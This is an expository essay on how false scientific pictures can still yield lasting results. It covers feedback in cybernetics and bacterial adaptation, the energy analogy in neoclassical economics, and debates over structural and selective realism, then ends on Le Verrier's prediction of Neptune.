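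Ashby's machine adapts without containing any description of the right answer, which impressed many people at the time. But it searches at random, and random search takes far too long in a large system. If each of 100 parts has an even chance of being right on any trial, and all must be right at once, the search takes about 2¹⁰⁰ trials on average, or more than 10³⁰. If each part can keep its setting once it is right, the search takes only about eight trials. Ashby recognised the problem and concluded that a large brain must consist of parts that can adapt fairly independently. Learning methods that work out which way to change each weight, such as backpropagation, avoid random search.

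### Feedback in the body and in bacteria

Physiologists adopted engineers' methods for analysing feedback. In the late 1950s the American neurologist Lawrence Stark measured how strongly and how quickly the pupil responds to light, and used feedback theory to work out when it would become unstable. He then shone a narrow beam at the edge of the pupil, so that a slight contraction shut out the light and a slight widening let it all in. The pupil began to oscillate at roughly the rate he expected. Doctors now also use feedback to treat some people with diabetes, with pumps that measure blood sugar and adjust the insulin automatically.

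One of the best examples came from the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which swims in straight runs interrupted by random tumbles. When the concentration of a chemical that attracts it rises, it tumbles less and so keeps going. If the concentration then stays the same, its rate of tumbling returns to almost exactly the old value, which leaves it able to respond to the next change. Simple feedback, in which the correction is proportional to the error, would not do this, because some error has to remain for there to be any correction.

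Engineers solve this with integral feedback, in which the correction depends on the sum of all past errors. Bacteria do it chemically. Let A be the fraction of the cell's receptors that are active, which sets how often it tumbles, and m the average number of methyl groups (small chemical tags) on each receptor. More tags make receptors more active. One enzyme adds tags at a steady rate R, and another removes them only from active receptors, at the rate BA. So

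dm/dt = R − BA

The tags stop changing only when A = R/B, however much attractant there is. If R is 1 and B is 3, a third of the receptors are then active. If extra attractant lowers that to a tenth, m rises, at first at a rate of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, until a third are active again. The total change in m is B times the sum over time of R/B − A, which is integral feedback.

Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed a mechanism of this kind in 1997. Two years later they and their colleagues raised the tag-adding enzyme to as much as 50 times its normal level. This changed the rate of tumbling and the speed of adaptation a great deal, but the bacteria still returned accurately to their starting rate. In 2000 Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues, including the control theorist John Doyle, identified the mechanism as integral feedback. The analogy is formal, since no part of the bacterium does the job of a separate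 controller.

Cybernetics deserves only part of the credit for this. Engineers had used integral feedback for decades, and Nicolas Minorsky had analysed it in 1922 for steering ships. Physiologists also knew before 1943 that the body regulates itself. But Rosenblueth had worked with the American physiologist Walter Cannon, who coined the word homeostasis for that regulation, and his collaboration with Wiener joined the two traditions. According to McCulloch's essay *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, they added the idea that in organisms and machines alike, the information going round the circuit matters, not the energy.

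### Set points and the universal science

The thermostat became the standard picture of homeostasis, with a fixed target for each quantity. This picture is often wrong. Blood pressure falls during sleep and rises when a person is about to need it to. During a fever, the body works to keep its temperature higher than usual. In 1988 the American researchers Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer proposed the term allostasis, or stability through change, for regulation that anticipates needs and changes its targets.

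The critics are right that the body's targets are not fixed, but it is less clear that the concept of homeostasis needs replacing. Cannon described homeostasis as "a condition which may vary, but which is relatively constant", and engineers have long built controllers whose targets move. The simple thermostat picture was wrong, but the mathematics of feedback still applies when targets change.

Others think that physiologists and psychologists have used feedback too little. Yin, in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, argues that organisms are collections of negative feedback systems that control what they perceive, not their own movements. A driver in a gusty wind, for example, constantly varies the steering to keep the car in nearly the same position in the lane. On this view, experiments that treat behaviour as a response to a stimulus misrepresent cause and effect, because in a closed loop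 the stimulus and the behaviour continuously affect each other.

The larger ambition did not last. Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) named the new field and defined it as the study of "control and communication in the animal and the machine". Its followers applied it to brains, economies and whole societies. Pickering says it flourished from the late 1940s into the 1960s and has continued to change since. Few universities set up departments of cybernetics. Control engineers, computer scientists and neuroscientists took over most of its problems, and each group developed methods that the others did not need. Negative feedback occurs in all their subjects, but knowing that a system contains feedback explains little until someone has measured what the system senses, how strongly it responds and how long it takes.

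## What happened when economics borrowed the physics of energy?

In the early 1870s the English economist William Stanley Jevons and the French economist Léon Walras, working separately, proposed that the value of a good depends on its marginal utility, the satisfaction a person gets from the last unit of it. Both noticed that their equations resembled those of mechanics, and later writers developed this resemblance into a detailed analogy with energy. Their school, neoclassical economics, still supplies the standard theory of how consumers choose. In 1989 the American historian of economics Philip Mirowski charged that the school had taken equations from physics without the law that makes sense of them.

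### A market as a lever

Jevons wrote in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871) that the laws of exchange resemble those of a lever in equilibrium. Physicists find a lever's balance point by imagining a tiny movement and requiring that it do no net work. Jevons likewise imagined a tiny trade and required that it bring no net pleasure.

Walras (1909), in *Économique et Mécanique*, set out the comparison in parallel equations, using a steelyard, a balance with arms of unequal length. Let r be the strength of a person's last satisfied need for a good, v the good's value on the market, and dq a small change in the amount the person holds. On the steelyard, P is the weight on an arm, L the arm's length, and ds the small distance its end moves. In slightly modernised form, the argument runs as follows:

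| | Exchange of two goods | Steelyard |
|---|---|---|
| A small movement brings no gain | r₁dq₁ + r₂dq₂ = 0 | P₁ds₁ + P₂ds₂ = 0 |
| Movements that the market or the beam allows | v₁dq₁ + v₂dq₂ = 0 | L₂ds₁ + L₁ds₂ = 0 |
| Result | r₁/r₂ = v₁/v₂ | P₁/P₂ = L₂/L₁ |

If a loaf costs twice as much as an apple, a person buys until the last loaf is worth twice as much to them as the last apple, just as a 2 kg weight balances a 1 kg weight hung twice as far from the pivot. But a need weakens as a person satisfies it, so a trader has one best place to stop, whereas a weight pulls equally hard however the beam tilts, so an ideal beam balances at any angle. Walras noted this difference, but concluded that the theories differed only in that anyone can observe a balance, while needs are private.

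The Irish economist Francis Edgeworth made a bolder comparison in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), between the greatest happiness and the physical principles of maximum energy. Jevons explained the reasoning in a review of the book. Since the methods of the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange could handle the invisible energy of electricity, they might handle the invisible energy of pleasure too. Maxwell had used those methods to calculate with currents whose inner workings he could not see.

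### Fisher's table

The most explicit version came from the American economist Irving Fisher, who studied at Yale under the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs. Fisher, in *Mathematical investigations in the theory of value and prices* (1892), matched the two sciences term by term. The core of his table is:

| In mechanics | In economics |
|---|---|
| A particle | An individual |
| Space | Commodity |
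| Force | Marginal utility or disutility |
| Work | Disutility |
| Energy | Utility |
| Energy = force × space | Utility = marginal utility × commodity |
| Equilibrium where net energy is greatest | Equilibrium where gain is greatest |

In the analogy, a person with three loaves and five apples is a particle at the point (3, 5). The marginal utility of bread pushes the particle towards more bread, and the disutility of paying for it pushes back. The particle comes to rest where these forces cancel along every axis.

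For this to work as it does in physics, the forces have to come from a potential, a function U whose slope in each direction is the force in that direction. If prices are the forces and x₁ and x₂ are the quantities of two goods, then

p₁ = ∂U/∂x₁ and p₂ = ∂U/∂x₂

The order in which one differentiates U makes no difference, so it follows that

∂p₁/∂x₂ = ∂p₂/∂x₁

For the analogy with energy to hold, an extra apple must change the price a person would pay for bread by as much as an extra loaf changes the price they would pay for apples. A force that meets the equivalent condition does the same work between two points by every route.

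Consumers need not meet this condition, because their prices are only proportional to marginal utilities. Fisher derived only this proportionality. Suppose someone with 100 francs gets utility ln a + b from a kilograms of salt and b metres of cloth. This person would choose exactly those amounts if salt cost 100/(a(1 + b)) francs per kilogram and cloth 100/(1 + b) francs per metre. The table gives the sum of price times change in quantity over many small steps from 1 kg of salt and no cloth to 2 kg and 1 metre, with the prices adjusting at each step.

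| Route | Salt, francs | Cloth, francs | Total, francs | Utility gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt first | 69.3 | 69.3 | 138.6 | 1.69 |
| Cloth first | 34.7 | 69.3 | 104.0 | 1.69 |

The utility gained is the same by both routes, but the total that stands in for work differs. This consumer is perfectly consistent, yet the prices are not the slopes of any potential. The economist Wade Hands points out in *More Light and Less Heat* (1992) that the condition would require people's demand for all goods to respond to income in the same proportion, so a household whose income doubled would buy twice as much of everything, including salt.

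### The missing conservation law

Mirowski goes further in *More Heat than Light* (1989). When a conservative force moves a particle, its work becomes kinetic energy, and the sum of kinetic and potential energy stays constant. If price corresponds to force and quantity to distance, then work corresponds to price times quantity, which is spending. Apart from a choice of sign, the sum of a person's utility and spending should then stay constant. *The History of Mathematics in Economics I* (Shells and Pebbles, 2015) explains the problem that money and satisfaction would have to be the same kind of thing.

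Mirowski concluded that the early neoclassical economists had copied the physics of energy without understanding it. He also objected that if they took the analogy seriously, they would have to accept that the order in which people consume things cannot affect their satisfaction, and that consuming something cannot change their tastes.

He was right that none of them had a workable conservation law, but this matters less for Jevons than for Fisher. A lever at rest has no kinetic energy, and the rule that a tiny movement does no net work holds whether or not energy is conserved. Jevons wrote in his preface that he had not dealt with the dynamical branches of economics at all. The missing law becomes a serious fault only when someone treats utility as a real store of energy, or expects an economy to move as a mechanical system does.

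### What the mathematicians said

Some mathematicians had objected long before Mirowski. In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand pointed out a flaw in Walras's account of how a market finds its price. Trades made before the price settles change how much people have of goods and money, and so how much they want to buy or sell afterwards. The final price therefore depends on those trades, whereas a lever's balance point does not depend on how the lever reached it. Walras's result holds only if nobody completes a trade before the market reaches its final price.

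Hermann Laurent, another French mathematician, refused in 1900 to accept that anyone could measure satisfaction. Walras replied that people measure their own needs whenever they decide what to buy. He added that physicists had no grounds to object, since the mathematician Henri Poincaré had called masses mere coefficients convenient in calculations.

Poincaré took a middle position in a 1901 letter that Walras printed with his article. He wrote that we can say one satisfaction is greater than another, but not that it is two or three times as great. He compared satisfaction to temperature before thermodynamics, when physicists measured temperature by the expansion of mercury, though any other substance would have worked as well. Walras could therefore represent satisfaction by any function that rises when satisfaction rises, as long as his conclusions did not depend on which function he chose.

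In 1906 the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra raised the most productive objection, in a review of a book by Walras's successor Vilfredo Pareto. If there are only two goods, there is always a utility function that fits a person's willingness to swap a little of one for a little of the other. With three or more goods, there may be no such function. With three goods, for example, a person might make a series of small trades, each a matter of indifference, and end up with the original amounts of two goods but more or less of the third. Economists call the question of when such a function exists the integrability problem.

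### Does the theory need energy?

Defenders of neoclassical economics can argue that the theory did not depend on physics. The Austrian economist Carl Menger reached marginal utility in 1871 without any mathematics, and *A Comment on Philip Mirowski's Analysis of Utility Theory* (1998) identifies him as the only founder who did not refer to the physics of his day. The German civil servant Hermann Gossen had already published the central rule in 1854, that people get the most from their money when the last coin brings equal pleasure in every use. Walras made his own detailed comparison with physics 35 years after his main work, in what *Leon Walras's Mathematical Economics and the Mechanical Analogies* (Jolink and Van Daal, 1989) identifies as his last lecture to a scientific society in Lausanne.

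This reply is right about the idea of marginal utility but less convincing about its mathematical form. Jevons compared exchange to a lever in his preface from the first edition onward. In 1872 Antoine Paul Piccard, a colleague at Lausanne who taught mechanics, showed Walras how to derive demand from maximum utility. The historian Ivor Grattan-Guinness reviewed eight economists in *How Influential Was Mechanics in the Development of Neoclassical Economics?* (2010) and judged that the influence took several forms but was modest in practice.

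The stronger reply to Mirowski's objection, which follows Poincaré's letter, is that economists gave up the comparison between utility and energy. Pareto, and later the British economists John Hicks and Roy Allen in 1934, rebuilt the theory of choice on ordinal utility, which records only the order of a person's preferences. The consumer of salt and cloth would make the same choices if the utility function were a × eᵇ instead of ln a + b, but the move in the earlier table would then bring a gain of 4.44 instead of 1.69. Physicists cannot rescale energy this way, because differences in energy have a definite size. Ordinal utility therefore cannot be part of a conserved sum, and the theory of choice does not need it to be.

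### A condition that data can break

Volterra's problem led to something economists could use. In 1915 the economist Eugen Slutsky showed that if a person with income M maximises utility, the quantities bought must satisfy

∂x₁/∂p₂ + x₂ ∂x₁/∂M = ∂x₂/∂p₁ + x₁ ∂x₂/∂M

The left-hand side is the effect of a rise in the second good's price on purchases of the first, if the person also receives just enough extra money to make up for the loss. The right-hand side is the same effect with the two goods swapped. The consumer in the example buys p₂/p₁ kilograms of salt and M/p₂ − 1 metres of cloth, and both sides come to 1/p₁. So this consumer passes Slutsky's test despite failing the stricter one from mechanics. Hands reports that Paul Samuelson showed the converse in 1950, that if the effects are symmetric and meet a further condition that rules out perverse responses to price, the purchases maximize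 some utility function.

Potentials reappear when a person receives enough compensation for price changes to keep their satisfaction constant. That person's purchases are the slopes of a potential function, the smallest amount of money that buys that level of satisfaction. Prices play the part of distances and quantities play the part of forces, roughly the reverse of Fisher's arrangement. Carnot's comparison of heat to a waterfall also proved sound once entropy replaced heat as the thing that falls.

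Slutsky's condition can fail, so it can be tested. In 1980 Angus Deaton and John Muellbauer found that British spending data violated it. In 1998 Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori found that the purchases of single people in Canada satisfied the condition but those of couples did not. This makes sense because two people who bargain with each other need not behave like one person with one utility function.

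The test draws partly on mechanics, where mathematicians had long studied when a set of slopes belongs to a single function. But it does not use the idea that utility is a kind of energy, and Slutsky would not have needed that idea to derive it.

### How readers received Mirowski's book

Many economists rejected Mirowski's book. Walker (1991), in *Economics as Social Physics*, called its theses untenable and complained that it ignored many features of neoclassical theory. The physicist Philip Anderson, reviewing it for *Physics Today*, praised its scholarship but thought Mirowski had misunderstood modern physics, which relies on conservation laws more than ever. He agreed that economists' followers had made excessive claims for the theory.

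Historians took the book more seriously. A 1991 conference at Duke University led to *Non-natural Social Science*, a volume of responses edited by de Marchi (1993). In it, Albert Jolink argued that Mirowski's case about Walras was circular. Avi Cohen accepted some of Mirowski's insights but thought he had greatly overstated the damage from the missing conservation law. Hands was convinced that the energy analogy had influenced neoclassical economics, above all in Fisher's work, but not that it had dominated it. He pointed to other influences, including Adam Smith's invisible hand, the habit of explaining markets by individual choices, and ordinary evidence that prices rise when demand exceeds supply.

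Mirowski has not changed his mind. He told Hands (2025), in *JHET Interviews*, that economists used to answer "I simply don't believe it", although Jevons, Walras and Fisher had all admitted in print that they were borrowing from physics. The texts support him on that point, at least for Fisher. Scholars still dispute how much the borrowing shaped the theory and whether a doubtful origin counts against it. The second question is easier, since a theory of consumers must be judged by what consumers do, regardless of its origin.

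### Where the analogy misled

The analogy did most harm when economists moved from one consumer to a whole market. Walras had imagined prices rising where demand exceeds supply and falling where supply exceeds demand. Samuelson wrote this as

dpᵢ/dt = kᵢ zᵢ(p)

where zᵢ is the excess of demand over supply for good i, and kᵢ is the speed at which its price adjusts. In the 1940s he hoped for a "correspondence principle", by which knowing that a market is stable would tell economists which way its prices would move after a change in tastes or supply.

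Hands argues that the hope makes sense only if the energy analogy is complete. If excess demands were the slopes of a potential, prices would always move uphill on its surface and could not go in circles. Slutsky's condition is too weak to guarantee this. In 1960 the American economist Herbert Scarf constructed an economy of three consumers and three goods whose prices cycle forever. In 1971 Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn disputed that the correspondence principle was a principle. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that the standard assumptions about individuals place almost no restrictions on the market's excess demand. A market may therefore have several equilibria, or one that it never reaches.

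Economists proved these mathematical results about their own theory, so the analogy did not stop them from finding its limits. But it left them expecting markets to settle down as mechanical systems do, and they took decades to learn how little their assumptions supported this. The energy analogy was fruitful, despite its drawbacks, in the theory of the single consumer, where it brought in mathematics that economists kept after they gave up measurable utility. It was mostly distorting in the theory of whole markets.

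## What survives when a false picture is given up?

Economists kept the mathematics of choice after they stopped treating satisfaction as a kind of energy. Physicists kept Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines after they gave up caloric, and Maxwell's equations after they gave up his ether. Philosophers disagree about what this means for current theories, because if a false theory can succeed, a theory's success may be a poor reason to believe it.

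### Laudan's list

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, used the history of science to argue against this. He counted a theory as successful if it had explained a range of things and made predictions that experiments confirmed, and he held that a theory cannot be even approximately true if its central objects do not exist. For example, if there were nothing like genes, no theory of genes could be close to the truth.

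Laudan listed a dozen theories that had succeeded although their central objects do not exist, including those of caloric, phlogiston (a substance that burning things supposedly gave off) and the optical and electromagnetic ethers. His best example was the wave theory of light, which assumed an optical ether and predicted a bright spot at the centre of a small disc's shadow. Experimenters then found the spot. He also noted that theories whose objects do exist had sometimes failed, as when eighteenth-century atomic theory did so badly that most chemists abandoned it.

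Laudan guessed that successful theories about unreal objects outnumbered those about real ones by about six to one, but he did not count them. His list is also uneven, since the theory of four bodily humours never had evidence comparable to that for caloric. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes a version of the argument, by the philosopher Stathis Psillos, that does not need the ratio. If current theories are true, then the caloric and ether theories were false. They succeeded anyway, so success does not depend on truth, and the realist loses the main reason for believing current theories.

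Realists reply in two main ways. In both, they concede that the old theories were false as wholes, but look for a true part that explains the theories' success.

### Fresnel's equations

In 1900, when critics in Paris were declaring science bankrupt because its theories kept collapsing, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré replied that "ruins can still be good for something". His main example was the work of Augustin Fresnel, who in 1823 calculated how much light a transparent surface reflects.

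Suppose light travelling through air meets glass at an angle i from the perpendicular and continues inside at a smaller angle r. Fresnel treated light as a sideways vibration of an elastic ether, and assumed that:

- the ether is equally stiff everywhere but denser in materials that slow light down
- the ether's motion along the surface is the same on both sides
- the reflected and refracted waves together carry away all the energy that arrives.

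Take vibrations parallel to the surface, and let the incoming wave have amplitude 1, the reflected wave R and the refracted wave X. Matching the motion on the two sides gives

1 + R = X

and matching the energy gives

(1 − R²) sin r cos i = X² sin i cos r

Solving these two equations gives

R = −sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

For vibrations in the plane that contains the rays, the same reasoning gives

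R = −tan(i − r) / tan(i + r)

The fraction of light reflected is R², where R is the amplitude of the reflected wave divided by that of the incoming wave. At an angle of incidence of 45 degrees, ordinary glass reflects 9.2 per cent of the light that vibrates parallel to its surface but only 0.85 per cent of the light that vibrates at right angles to this. When the angles of incidence and refraction, i and r, add up to 90 degrees, the denominator of the formula for the second kind of light, tan(i + r), becomes infinite, and the glass reflects none of it. This is why glare from glass or water can be polarised.

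Maxwell's theory contains no ether density or stiffness in its equations. It requires instead that the electric and magnetic fields along the surface be the same on both sides:

1 + R = X

(1 − R) sin r cos i = X sin i cos r

The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz derived the laws of reflection from electromagnetic theory in 1875. In that theory, the components of the electric and magnetic fields along the surface must each be equal on both sides. Multiplying these two conditions together gives Fresnel's energy equation, so both theories give the same amplitude for the reflected light. Poincaré concluded that Fresnel had found a true relation between things whose nature he had misunderstood.

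The British philosopher John Worrall revived this idea in 1989 as structural realism. He wanted to accept both the argument from miracles and the evidence of scientific revolutions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*. He described the continuity from Fresnel to Maxwell as "one of form or structure, not of content". *Against All Likelihood* (2026) quotes this description to support its own proposal to tie truth to mechanisms that stay the same.

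Fresnel's equations suit Maxwell's field better than they suit an elastic ether. In an elastic solid, the motion perpendicular to the surface, like the motion along it, would have to match on both sides, or the solid would tear or overlap. Fresnel left out the perpendicular condition. For vibrations in the plane of the rays, his formulas make the perpendicular motion change at the surface by a factor of the refractive index squared, as the perpendicular part of an electric field does.

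Fresnel's equations are an unusually favourable example for structural realists, because equations seldom survive a revolution unchanged. Newton's law of gravity survives in Einstein's theory only as an approximation, so structural realists count an equation as kept if the new theory yields it as a limiting case. Fresnel was also right that light carries energy and vibrates sideways, and these look like claims about what light is, not only about its equations. Stemeroff (2022) adds that the old and new theories must represent the same reality in some sense, since otherwise scientists might keep equations merely for convenience.

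### Newman's objection

Some structural realists define structure precisely by using a device that the British philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in 1929. It replaces each name for a hidden thing with "something". The claim "heating adds caloric to a body, and a body with more caloric is larger" becomes "there is something that heating adds to a body, and a body with more of it is larger". The new sentence can be true even though there is no caloric.

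The mathematician Max Newman had already found the weakness in such claims in 1928, when he criticised a similar view held by Bertrand Russell. In logic, a relation is any set of pairs. Suppose we learn from a theory only that three hidden objects stand in some relation with the structure of "heavier than", so that the first is related to the second and third, and the second to the third. Any three objects, such as a spoon, a planet and a cat, meet this condition, because the list (spoon, planet), (spoon, cat), (planet, cat) is a relation with that structure. We have therefore learned only that at least three objects exist.

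Theories also mention things we can observe, so a theory's Ramsey sentence can be false if its observable consequences are false. But if those consequences are true and there are enough objects, the sentence must be true. A structural realist who believes only this sentence therefore believes hardly more than someone who trusts the theory's predictions and has no opinion about things we can't observe.

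One answer is to count only natural relations, such as causation, and exclude arbitrary lists. This makes the claim substantial, but the realist must then know something about the relations besides their structure. Russell conceded as much in a letter to Newman, saying that he had not really meant that we know only structure. Other structural realists require a relation to determine what would happen in untried situations, which a list of pairs cannot do, but this also adds something to structure in the logician's sense.

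Fresnel's case suggests a simpler answer, since the symbols in his equations stand for things we can identify without the equations. We can measure the angles, and the squares of the amplitudes give the brightness, so a claim about how these are related can easily be false. Fresnel's successors also kept more than a rule about observable brightness, because his rule for amplitudes led to a correct prediction about phase. When light inside glass strikes the surface at a slant and the glass reflects all of it, his formulas give complex numbers. He took these to mean that vibrations in one direction fall behind those at right angles to them. For glass with a refractive index of 1.51, he calculated a lag of an eighth of a cycle at 54.6 degrees, and he confirmed it with a prism in which light reflects twice.

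Newman's objection is therefore serious for anyone who says we can know only structure. But it does not affect the historical observation that scientists often keep equations when they change their minds about what the equations describe.

### Did Laplace need caloric?

The other reply to Laudan is selective realism, which the philosophers Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos developed separately in the 1990s. Kitcher distinguished the posits a theory uses in its explanations from those its users merely presuppose. Psillos argued that a theory's success supports only the claims that were essential to that success.

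"Essential" is hard to define. For Psillos, a hypothesis is essential if the prediction does not follow without it and no other reasonable hypothesis could replace it. The philosopher Timothy Lyons objected that the existence of a substitute has no bearing on whether scientists used the original. Peter Vickers and Mario Alai therefore proposed a narrower test. If a hypothesis helps yield a prediction only because it implies some weaker claim, only the weaker claim deserves belief. Vickers worried that one could keep weakening the claim until only the mathematics was left, which would turn selective realism into structural realism, but Alai denies that this follows.

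Philosophers have tested selective realism mostly on the caloric theory of heat, and one of that theory's best results was Laplace's calculation of the speed of sound. Newton had assumed that air stays at a constant temperature when a sound wave passes through it, which makes the speed the square root of P/ρ, where P is the pressure and ρ the density. At 0°C this gives 280 metres per second, but the measured speed is 331. Laplace realised that a sound wave compresses air too quickly for the heat to escape, so the air warms up and pushes back harder.

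The calculation needs the heat that a fixed quantity of gas takes in when its pressure and volume V change slightly. This is proportional to

c₁ V dP + c₂ P dV

where c₁ is the heat that warms the gas by one degree at constant volume, and c₂ is the heat that does so at constant pressure. If no heat enters or leaves, this sum is zero, and so

dP/P = −(c₂/c₁) dV/V

The speed of sound is then the square root of (c₂/c₁)P/ρ. For air c₂/c₁ is 1.40, which gives 331 metres per second.

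Psillos holds that this success did not require heat to be a substance. Chang (2002), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, replies that beliefs about the properties of material caloric were central to the theory's successes. Caloric theorists explained why compression warms air by saying that it squeezes latent caloric into a form that a thermometer can detect. Laplace also built a detailed model of gases. According to Whewell, a nineteenth-century historian of science, each particle of matter in this model gathers caloric around itself. Whewell noted that the model depends entirely on heat being material and makes no sense if heat is vibration.

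The formula for the speed of sound supports Psillos's view. Caloric theory adds the claim that the total heat in a gas depends only on its present state. This claim is false, but the calculation does not use it, because the calculation deals only with one small change at a time. Carnot did use the claim to work out the heat capacity of air, and he got a wrong answer. Chang is probably right, though, about what Laplace and his contemporaries thought they were doing. Caloric gave them a reason to expect that compressed air would warm up, and a way to picture it. In the terms used for the earlier cases, caloric had a heuristic role here, and the formula's success was not good evidence for caloric.

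Chang also argues that part of a theory need not be true just because scientists keep it. Psillos answers that when claims that produced successes in an old theory go on producing them in a new one, the best explanation is that the claims are true. Putnam's argument also infers truth from the best explanation, so Psillos's answer will not persuade anyone who already rejects Putnam's. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, thinks that ordinary standards for judging historical accounts can settle the historical part of the dispute, and applies them to what Joseph Black and Antoine Lavoisier wrote about whether heat is material.

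### Two theories of heat in one diagram

Votsis and Schurz (2012), in *A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat*, compare the caloric and modern theories of heat by drawing a frame for each. A frame lists a concept's attributes and the values they can take. The frame for a bird, for example, might include the attribute "foot" with the possible values "webbed" and "clawed".

For the expansion of heated bodies, the two frames have the same shape:

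| | Heating adds | This increases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caloric theory | Caloric | Repulsion between caloric particles | The body expands |
| Modern theory | Energy of moving molecules | Internal pressure | The body expands |

Votsis and Schurz's other example is the latent heat of melting ice. Black said that caloric combines with the water, whereas on the modern account the energy breaks bonds between molecules. Votsis and Schurz admit that Black's explanation was ad hoc, and the two accounts share little beyond the idea of a hidden cause. They still conclude that both examples support structural realism, because the chains of relations survived when the fluid was abandoned.

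The evidence is weaker than they suggest. They examine only two of the five successes they list for caloric, and what the theories share is very general. Many quantities could fill the middle column of the table, an objection close to Newman's. Even the relation between heat and volume has exceptions, since water shrinks as it warms from 0°C to 4°C. Laplace's formula is better evidence because it gives a specific number.

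### What each case kept

The table applies both replies to Fresnel's ether and the earlier cases. It counts only what the analogy's original field kept.

| Analogy | What the field kept | Structural realist's explanation | Selective realist's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light as waves in an elastic ether | An equation | The reflection formulas hold for fields | Light vibrates sideways and carries energy |
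| Heat engine as waterfall | An equation | The limit depends only on temperatures | Reversible engines do the most work |
| Maxwell's cells and wheels | An equation | The field equations hold without cells | Space can store energy and carry waves |
| Atom as solar system | A quantity (hydrogen's energies) | The energy formula holds without orbits | Atoms have fixed energy states |
| Nucleus as liquid drop | A quantity (surface energy) | The formula needs extra terms | Nucleons attract only near neighbours |
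| Organism as feedback machine | A method | The same loop equations apply | Errors do correct behaviour |
| Utility as energy | A method | Maximisation works without conservation | People can rank what they want |
| Atom as vortex ring | Nothing | No success to explain | No success to explain |
| Neuron as switch | Nothing lasting in physiology | No success to explain | No success to explain |

The vortex atom and the neuron as a switch do not threaten realism, because they achieved little in their own fields. The hardest case for realists is still Sommerfeld's formula. Vickers explains its success by the structure it shares with Dirac's theory, but this explanation is only partial.

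The table also depends partly on vocabulary. Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, points out that dropping a word can hide continuity between theories, and keeping one can hide a radical change. Chemists kept the word "atom", which originally meant something indivisible, after they learned that atoms have parts. If physicists had called entropy "caloric", Carnot's theory might look less like a theory that was given up.

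### Choosing the true part in advance

The American philosopher Kyle Stanford objects that realists pick out the true part of a theory with hindsight. They use present theories to decide both which of an old theory's claims were right and which produced its successes, so the two sets of claims naturally agree. Psillos replies that one can find the source of a theory's success without knowing what will replace the theory. Newton's theory explained 531 arcseconds per century of the slow turning of Mercury's orbit. Einstein accepted that explanation, made sure that his own theory gave Newton's law as a limiting case, and accounted for the remaining 43 arcseconds.

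Einstein, however, was already building the replacement. Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, shows how badly leading scientists judged their own theories when no replacement was in sight:

- Maxwell wrote that when energy travels between bodies, "there must be a medium or substance in which the energy exists".
- Lavoisier found it hard to conceive of the effects of heat without a subtle fluid.
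- The German biologist August Weismann argued in 1892 that different kinds of cell must contain different hereditary material. Biologists now know that most cells in a body carry the same DNA and use different parts of it.

Each of them judged a claim indispensable, and later scientists dropped it. Stanford argues that if they could not tell which parts of their theories would last, we have no good reason to think that we can.

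The record is not quite as bad as his examples suggest. In a joint memoir on heat, Laplace and Lavoisier left open whether heat was a fluid or a motion. In their research they used a principle that held on either view, that the quantity of free heat stays the same in simple mixtures. Maxwell rederived his light waves in 1865 without the cells and wheels of his earlier model. In both cases, the scientists found a claim that gave their results without the doubtful picture. This is the test Vickers and Alai recommend, and Laplace, Lavoisier and Maxwell did not need a later theory to apply it.

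Recent proposals differ in how much they depend on hindsight. *Cosmology as Representation* (2026) holds that a set of "informational invariants" survives, which any later theory of the universe will have to respect. If only the later theory shows which invariants these are, the proposal does not help much in advance. *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction* (2025) argues that physicists can find a theory's superfluous mathematics by studying the theory itself. It also predicts that the empirical structure of current theories will last, on the grounds that the empirical structure of past theories did. This prediction is safer than Putnam's but less informative about unobservable things.

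Before we know whether a theory or an analogy will survive, we can at least try to derive its results from weaker assumptions. If this works, the results give no reason to believe the stronger claim, though it may still be a useful source of ideas. If it does not work, the claim may be true, or nobody may yet have thought of the alternative. Maxwell could give up his wheels because his equations gave the same results without them, but he kept the medium because he could not imagine how energy could exist in empty space.

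## How much do the famous cases prove, given how they were chosen?

Nobody has counted false analogies, just as Laudan did not count his successful false theories. Historians mostly write about the analogies that proved useful or had famous supporters, so their cases cannot show how often a false analogy is useful.

Judging false analogies by the famous cases is survivorship bias, since people remember those cases because they succeeded. Ratti and Zuchowski note that scientists usually abandon a failed research strategy without describing it in detail, so failed analogies "leave few traces in the published record". They think the vortex atom still interests philosophers because some of its supporters were so eminent.

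An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose scientists have used 1,000 false analogies, 20 of them fruitful, and historians remember 90 per cent of the fruitful ones but only 2 per cent of the sterile ones.

| | Fruitful | Sterile | Share that were fruitful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All false analogies | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Those that historians remember | 18 | About 20 | About 48% |

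Someone who knew only the remembered cases would think that false analogies succeed nearly half the time. The size of the error depends on how much more likely historians are to remember a fruitful analogy than a sterile one. The ratio is 90/2 = 45 in this example, but nobody knows the real one. When half of the remembered analogies are fruitful, the true share is 50 per cent if historians remember both kinds equally well, 17 per cent if they are 5 times as likely to remember the fruitful ones, and 2 per cent if they are 45 times as likely.

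Despite the selection bias, one good case is enough to show that a false picture can lead to a lasting result. Even a 2 per cent success rate might justify trying such analogies if each attempt takes little time and money. But a scientist cannot judge from the famous cases how likely the next analogy is to succeed.

### The planet Vulcan

In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier attributed irregularities in Uranus's motion to the pull of an unknown planet and calculated where it should be. Astronomy's *March 11, 1811* (2026) recounts that his French colleagues showed little interest, so he wrote to Johann Galle in Berlin. Galle found Neptune on the day the letter arrived, within a degree of the predicted position.

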